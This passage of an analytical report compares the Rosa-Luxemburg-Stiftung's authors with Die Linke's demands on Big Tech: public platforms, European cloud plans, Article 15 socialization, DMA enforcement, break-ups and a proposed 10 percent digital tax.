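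Anastasia Blinzov of the foundation wants the travel data managed by democratically controlled *data trustees*, independent bodies that hold data for others and decide who may use it. She thinks only providers that serve the common good should have access. This restriction could work for records of people's journeys, but not for timetables, which EU rules require operators to make available without discrimination.

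In 2021, public transport companies controlled more than half of German mobility platforms, and ten municipal platforms had started since 2018. This supports the claim that cities can run such services, but it doesn't show how many people use them. They also compete with Google Maps, which comes installed on most Android phones. Some public platforms still rely on private technology. Berlin's transport company, for example, launched its app Jelbi in 2019 with software from Trafi, a Lithuanian firm. Attac hopes that a growing network of municipal platforms could push purely profit-seeking providers out of the market, but a better public app cannot do that alone as long as private ones remain free to operate.

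### A public stack for Europe

Cities also rent computing power and buy chips, and no city can produce either for itself. In the same comment that introduced the Authoritarian Stack, Bria therefore calls for investment in "public infrastructures", meaning clouds, chips, identity systems and defence platforms. She does not specify whether the state should own them.

She set out her EuroStack initiative in a 2025 study that she led for the Bertelsmann Stiftung. It proposes strengthening European suppliers at every layer, from raw materials and chips to cloud services and AI, at an estimated cost of 300 billion euros over ten years. Governments would help with investment and favour European products in public contracts, but private companies would own much of the result. About a hundred companies and associations, including Airbus and the French cloud provider OVHcloud, called for a similar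 policy in an open letter in March 2025.

The rival plan is *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), by Rikap, the economist Cédric Durand, Edemilson Paraná, Paolo Gerbaudo and Paris Marx. A non-profit consortium of states would provide the cloud, and autonomous public agencies would manage it. New institutions with representatives of the state and civil society would govern search engines and large AI models. Private companies could still sell their services in a public marketplace designed to prevent lock-in. Governments would finance the system and secure demand for it by moving their own contracts away from Big Tech.

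The two sides agree that Europe depends too heavily on American companies. They disagree about whether European ownership is enough, which depends on the danger in question. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even when the data is stored in Europe. Using a private European provider outside US jurisdiction largely solves that problem. It does not solve lock-in, because a European monopoly can also raise its prices.

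European owners can also sell to American companies, as BMW and Mercedes-Benz did in 2025 when they sold FreeNow, one of the apps in the mobility study, to Lyft, Uber's main American competitor. A government could block some sales with investment controls, but public ownership or a cooperative with strict rules on resale gives firmer protection. Rikap and her co-authors have the stronger case on control, although their plan requires much more of governments.

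Cost is the most obvious objection to both. EuroStack's 300 billion euros comes to 30 billion a year, a small fraction of what the three big American cloud companies spend on data centres. Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by American technology companies, estimates the true cost of EuroStack at more than 5 trillion euros. The group has an interest in a high figure, but 300 billion would hardly be enough to replace everything Europe buys from the United States. Bria would build on existing European companies and use public contracts to give them customers. Rikap and her co-authors would pool money from several states and redirect what governments already pay to Big Tech. They also question whether society needs every digital service the industry wants to build.

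Their consortium is also meant to address the problem of scale, since it could include countries outside Europe. But each additional government slows decisions. Gaia-X, a Franco-German cloud project announced in 2019, was less ambitious than either plan. It mainly produced standards and certification rules, and it admitted the big American providers as members.

A state that runs the cloud and the identity system could use them to watch its citizens. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* calls for autonomous management, civil society oversight and strict safeguards against abuse. These measures help only as long as governments respect them. Bria describes how the Trump administration used algorithms to automate cuts in welfare and health care, and a government with similar aims could one day take over a public European system. Private ownership is no reliable protection, as Palantir's work for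 ICE shows, but spreading data across several operators is easier than trusting one. Bria's comment offers democratic purpose as the answer and barely discusses institutional safeguards.

Rikap and her co-authors answer the criticism that public bodies innovate poorly by pointing to a publicly led international research network and to the marketplace, where companies would still compete. The internet began as a publicly funded research network. But running a reliable service for millions of users is a different skill, and their plan would require recruiting people whom Big Tech can pay far more.

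### Article 15 and socialization

All these proposals build or buy an alternative and leave the existing companies with their owners. Article 15 of Germany's constitution also allows the state to take private enterprises into common ownership. A law may transfer land, natural resources and means of production to public ownership or other forms of common economic management "for the purpose of socialization". It must set the type and amount of compensation, balancing the interests of the public and the owners fairly. Socialization changes the purpose for which a whole enterprise or sector is run, whereas ordinary expropriation under Article 14 takes particular property for a particular public purpose, such as a field for a road.

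No German parliament has used Article 15 to socialize a company. The article became widely known through the campaign against large landlords in Berlin, where 59.1 percent voted in September 2021 to socialize the holdings of companies with more than 3,000 flats. An expert commission appointed by the city government concluded in 2023 that this would be legally possible.

Scholz and Bria do not apply Article 15 to digital companies. The mobility study mainly recommends that municipalities run their own platforms, which does not require Article 15. Scholz comes closest to applying it with his idea of cooperatives inside Uber. He imagines a "hostile takeover by workers" after an antitrust case, but that would rest on American competition law.

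Using the article against Big Tech would raise difficulties that the Berlin campaign did not face. Lawyers disagree on whether "means of production" covers service companies or only industrial plant. A German law could reach Amazon's data centres around Frankfurt, but the code that runs them, the patents and most of the engineers are in other countries. EU rules on the free movement of capital would also apply. A German company with its software and staff in the country would be a more realistic candidate, but it is not the kind of company these authors worry about most.

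## Break-up, regulation and taxation, and what Die Linke has adopted

Competition law leaves a company in private hands and limits what it can do with its market position. Cecilia Rikap and Cédric Durand doubt that this is enough to control Big Tech. Die Linke wants stronger competition law, the break-up of digital monopolies and a tax on their sales.

### Three ways to limit a platform's power

A *break-up* splits a company into parts with separate owners. If Amazon had to sell its marketplace, the lamp maker from the earlier example would no longer depend on a company that can also sell its own lamps. But the marketplace's new owner would still hold the lamp maker's reviews and attract the same buyers, so it could raise the charge by the same 3.37 euros per lamp before the lamp maker would leave.

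An *interoperability duty* requires a service to work with its rivals. If WhatsApp has to exchange messages with Signal, a user can switch without losing touch with anyone, which weakens the network effect. A related duty would let sellers take their reviews and customer contacts to another site. That kind of lock-in accounted for 2.62 of the 3.37 euros in the lamp example.

A *gatekeeper rule* sets out in advance what the largest platforms may not do. Under older competition law, an authority has to prove each abuse separately, which can take years. The European Commission fined Google 2.4 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and Google's last appeal failed only in September 2024.

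The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has imposed such rules since March 2024. Amazon may not use its sellers' confidential data to compete with them, rank its own products above theirs or stop them from charging less elsewhere. A company normally falls under the law if it has annual EU sales of at least 7.5 billion euros or a market value of at least 75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. By May 2024 the Commission had named seven such "gatekeepers": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok's owner ByteDance. It can fine them up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated breaches. If a company breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can order it to sell parts of its business.

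### The Brussels debate of December 2021

On 9 December 2021, while the European Parliament was still negotiating the DMA, the foundation's Brussels office held an online debate about it with the Danish organization DEO and three left-wing parties, including Die Linke. The speakers were the journalist Staffan Dahllöf and Nora Friese-Wendenburg, an assistant to Die Linke's MEP Martin Schirdewan.

According to Fertl's *How will the EU regulate the tech giants?*, the foundation's report of the evening, Friese-Wendenburg welcomed the DMA but thought it too narrow. She counted some 20 companies worldwide that act as gatekeepers and warned that the draft would affect only the largest. The Commission has since listed seven, which confirms her warning. She also argued that individual member states are too weak to influence these companies, and feared that lobbying would make MEPs from other groups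 drop their better ideas.

Dahllöf was more worried about a second law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content. Friese-Wendenburg opposed making platforms liable for what users post, because faulty filters might then delete legal material. Dahllöf replied that many platforms would use filters anyway, given the amount of content and the political pressure.

According to Fertl, neither speaker called for a break-up. Fertl quotes MEPs who described the DMA as "less about breaking these monopolies up than breaking them open". Among the foundation's authors, Trebor Scholz came closer to calling for a break-up with his idea of a workers' takeover of Uber.

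### Can competition law reach knowledge?

Durand and Rikap, writing during the pandemic, welcomed the new interest in antitrust but thought it was too narrow. *Intellectual monopoly capitalism*, their article in Social Europe, argues that the problem is a concentrated ability to understand and coordinate economic life, which goes well beyond a large share of one market. Apple, for example, owns hardly any factories but controls its supply chain through design and patents. Data from cloud customers also helps the technology companies enter new industries. By their figures, the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba held 4.9 percent of the world's stored data in 2015 and 22.8 percent in 2020.

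A break-up would not necessarily stop this process. If Google's search engine and cloud business became separate companies, both could keep copies of the same algorithms and go on collecting data. Durand and Rikap therefore want yearly public audits of large algorithmic systems, patent waivers in emergencies, and a digital commons of data, algorithms and infrastructure.

Supporters of antitrust can answer with a case from 1956, when the American government made the telephone company AT&T license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that other companies, mostly young and small ones, then built more inventions on those patents, except in telephone equipment, where AT&T was still dominant and could shut rivals out. That exception is a good argument for combining licences with a break-up. Lina Khan, who later headed the US Federal Trade Commission,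 also argued in 2019 that separating a platform from its own businesses that compete on it removes its reason to favour them.

Enforcement in 2025 and early 2026 gives both sides some support. In April 2025 the Commission imposed its first DMA fines, 500 million euros on Apple for restricting how app developers could point customers to cheaper offers and 200 million on Meta for making users choose between a subscription and tracking. Meta's fine was less than a day's revenue, but the company also agreed to offer advertising based on less personal data from January 2026. The interoperability duty has achieved less so far. The first outside apps to connect to WhatsApp in Europe, in November 2025, were the little-known BirdyChat and Haiku. Signal had declined on privacy grounds.

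Attempts to break up Big Tech companies failed in two major American cases. In September 2025, a judge who had found that Google illegally monopolized search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. In November, another judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's bid to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta, because Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube.

These defeats give little support to Durand and Rikap's argument, because neither judge held that competition law cannot deal with knowledge. The judge in the Google case ordered the company to share parts of its search index and data on users' searches with competitors. In January 2026 the Commission also began to specify how Google must share search data under the DMA. Such sharing is much less than a digital commons, since only qualifying rivals get the data, but it covers the kind of resource that Durand and Rikap thought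 antitrust would miss.

Their argument is stronger on cloud computing, the source of much of the dependence Rikap describes. The DMA covers cloud services in principle, but no cloud service was subject to its gatekeeper duties when the Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in November 2025. The law's thresholds count users, which suits a social network better than a cloud service whose customers are other companies.

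Politics may limit enforcement more than either theory does. The Christian Democrats' foundation, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2025), argued that Trump's return ended the broad agreement on antitrust between the United States and Europe under President Biden. In *Big Tech Wants a Say in EU Law* (June 2025), the journalist Svenja Bergt attacked a proposal to give American companies a say in how the EU applies its rules in return for tariff concessions. A country that exports many cars to the United States has reason to hesitate before supporting a large fine.

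### What Die Linke demands

Die Linke's leadership submitted its draft 2025 election programme, printed in the party's *Antragsheft Außerordentlicher Parteitag* (2024), to a party congress on 18 January 2025. In the chapter on digital policy, the party promises to use all legal scope for breaking up digital monopolies, to strengthen antitrust law and its enforcement, and to ban personalized online advertising. Basic Thinking, a German technology site, quotes the party as wanting antitrust law with "sharp teeth" online. The draft's digital chapter contains this demand but not the phrase.

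German law offers some of that scope. Since 2023 the Federal Cartel Office has been able to order a company to sell assets without having to prove abuse, but only as a last resort after investigating a whole sector. Like Article 15, this power would be much harder to use against an American company. The draft doesn't specify which company to break up or where to split it.

The party is more specific about public infrastructure. It wants public bodies to buy or commission proprietary software only in exceptional cases, so that one town can reuse what another has paid for. It also wants private companies that provide public services to release the resulting data, anonymized and free of charge. The draft also supports public and cooperative platforms, and a single fibre-optic network open to all providers instead of several competing networks.

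In July 2026 the party's MPs went further in a Bundestag motion, *Für ein Internet ohne kommerzielle Werbung* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), which proposes banning all tracking for advertising. Dominant map services, social networks, search engines and AI chatbots would then have to stop selling advertising altogether. Large platforms would also get "platform councils", modelled on works councils, in which users and civil society groups would make binding decisions on default settings, recommendations and moderation.

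The MPs point to Wikipedia as proof that a very large site can do without advertising. Wikipedia is a favourable example because volunteers write it and text is cheap to store and deliver. A video platform or search engine costs far more to run. The motion asks for at least 50 million euros a year for open-source platforms. Meta took in 134.9 billion dollars in 2023, or more than 50 million euros every four hours, and about 99 percent of it came from advertising.

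The motion also reverses Friese-Wendenburg's position of 2021. Vogtschmidt and colleagues want commercial platforms to lose their exemption from liability for users' posts, while non-commercial platforms without advertising would keep it. They admit that this would create an infrastructure of surveillance and strict control of users on the commercial platforms, but they expect it to make the non-commercial ones more attractive. People who stay on Instagram because their friends are there would be subject to that surveillance and control.

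They call breaking up digital companies important but leave it out of the motion. They do speak of using socialization to reverse the companies' growing influence, and they cite an interview with campaigners who want to socialize ImmoScout24, which is a more practical target than Amazon because it is a German property site. For their constitutional argument, however, they cite Article 14, on the social duties of property owners, rather than Article 15, which allows socialization.

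In the main resolution of its June 2026 congress in Potsdam, Die Linke (2026) describes a growing dependence on American digital companies and proposes an alliance with countries of the Global South. It expects these countries to benefit from technological independence as much as Europe would. The party's basic programme is still the Erfurt programme of 2011, which it plans to finish revising by autumn 2027, according to Die Linke's *Zukunft, Hoffnung, Sozialismus* (2026).

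### The digital tax

The party's most detailed proposal is a tax on turnover. In the Bundestag motion *Steuergerechtigkeit im digitalen Zeitalter* (21/2536), Achelwilm, Wissler and colleagues (2025) ask for at least 10 percent on German sales from advertising, social media, search engines, user data, online marketplaces, AI applications and platform brokerage. The tax would apply to companies with worldwide turnover of at least 250 million euros.

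Tax authorities normally tax profits, but a digital company can shift its profits abroad by paying high licence fees to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Sales are harder to move because they arise where the users live. The motion cites an estimate that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft paid 3.4 percent tax on their German profits in 2024. Most companies in Germany pay about 30 percent.

If Meta sold advertising worth 1 billion euros in Germany, an invented figure, it would owe 100 million euros, because its worldwide turnover is far above the threshold. In 2023 Meta's net profit was 29 percent of its revenue. At that margin, it would earn 290 million euros in Germany, and the new tax would take about 34 percent of that. A normal 30 percent tax on the same profit would bring in 87 million euros, and the estimated 3.4 percent only about 10 million. For Meta, the proposed rate is therefore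 fairly close to ordinary taxation.

The tax would hit companies with thin margins much harder. A marketplace with 300 million euros in worldwide turnover, 100 million of it in Germany, and a 5 percent margin would make a profit of 5 million euros in Germany and owe 10 million in tax. The low threshold would make more companies of this size subject to the tax. The equivalent taxes in France, Italy and Spain are 3 percent and apply only to companies with worldwide turnover above 750 million euros.

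Platforms can also pass the tax on, and the harder they are to leave, the more of it they can pass on. In the earlier example, Amazon takes 4.50 euros in commission on each lamp. To keep that amount after a 10 percent tax on commissions, it would have to charge 5 euros. The lamp maker would pay the extra 50 cents because leaving would cost it more. After Britain introduced a digital tax in 2020, Amazon raised sellers' fees there and Google added a surcharge to advertisers' bills.

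Die Linke's parliamentary group sees an advantage in higher prices, which its tax paper argues would make personalized advertising less attractive (Fraktion Die Linke, *Hebammenhilfevertrag*, 2026, where the tax paper follows an unrelated one on midwives). On a marketplace, the same effect would be unwelcome because it would fall on small sellers.

The group expects revenue of 3 to 4 billion euros a year. It took the 2024 receipts of France, Italy and Spain, scaled them up to the size of the German economy and multiplied them to reflect a rate of 10 percent instead of 3. The estimate assumes that companies would report the same taxable sales at more than three times the rate. The group expects the lower threshold to bring in additional revenue.

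Culture Minister Wolfram Weimer proposed a related idea, a 10 percent levy on platforms that use media content, but Economy Minister Katherina Reiche has rejected it. The most serious objection to a digital tax is that the United States might retaliate. Canada announced in June 2025 that it would drop its tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it, yet the group's paper still lists Canada among the countries that have one. The motion does not discuss what Germany should do if the United States responded with tariffs. The group acknowledges that an international agreement on taxing large companies could have made a digital tax largely unnecessary, but the United States withdrew from it in 2025.

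Die Linke is in opposition, so it cannot pass either motion without votes from other parties.

### How much comes from the foundation?

The table below compares the foundation's main texts on Big Tech with the party's draft programme and its two motions. A demand marked "party only" may still appear in the foundation's other publications.

| Demand | Foundation's authors | Die Linke | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
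| Open-source software in public bodies | Morozov and Bria | Draft programme | Shared |
| Access to data from public contractors | Morozov and Bria | Draft programme | Shared |
| Public or cooperative platforms | Scholz; 2021 mobility study | Draft programme; 2026 motion | Shared |
| Data trustees for travel data | Anastasia Blinzov | No matching demand | Foundation only |
| Workers' cooperatives inside Uber | Scholz | No matching demand | Foundation only |
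| Break-up of digital monopolies | Scholz imagines a workers' takeover after an antitrust case | Draft programme | Partly shared |
| Digital tax of at least 10 percent | Fertl criticizes low tax payments but proposes no rate | 2025 motion | Party only |
| No advertising on dominant services | Fertl reports a proposed ban on targeted advertising to minors | 2026 motion | Party only |

The overlap is considerable, but people with no tie to the foundation make similar demands. Weimer, who serves in a conservative-led government, proposed his 10 percent levy before Die Linke tabled its motion. *Bessere Plattformen für alle* (2026), from the Greens in the Bundestag, calls for a levy on large technology companies' advertising revenue to pay for media education. In 2019 the American senator Elizabeth Warren was campaigning to break up Amazon, Google and Facebook. Die Linke's draft programme also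 calls for breaking up monopolies among slaughterhouses, dairies and retailers.

Neither motion cites a foundation text. Achelwilm and colleagues rely on the Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, a tax justice group, and on the European Commission's 2018 proposal. On break-ups, the 2026 motion cites Rebalance Now, a German group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The missing citations are weak evidence that the foundation had no influence, since politicians do not always credit the people who gave them an idea.

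Die Linke's demand for break-ups cannot come from Rikap's talk at the foundation in March 2025 or from Bria's later comment, because the party published its draft programme in December 2024. In its digital agenda of August 2017, the party was already arguing for more common goods in place of complete commercialization, drawing on the economist Elinor Ostrom (Die Linke, 2017). The agenda predates Morozov and Bria's study, which the foundation's New York office published in 2018, but not Scholz's text on cooperatives, which appeared in January 2016.

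The foundation and the party also have personal links. Ines Schwerdtner, who once worked for the foundation, signed the tax motion, though she could be expected to as party co-chair and a member of the Bundestag. Schirdewan's assistant took part in the 2021 debate with the Brussels office, but she was there to explain the party's work on the law and may have influenced the foundation more than it influenced her.

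The smart city offers the best evidence of influence on Die Linke. When Morozov and Bria presented the German edition of their study in Berlin, the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung listed Katalin Gennburg, Die Linke's spokesperson on smart cities in the Berlin state parliament, alongside the speakers. Years later, the party wrote in its draft programme that the smart city must not remain a business model for large corporations and that new technologies belong in citizens' hands. This is very close to Morozov and Bria's argument, and Gennburg had direct contact with their work. But proving that the sentence came from them would require evidence from the people who drafted it.
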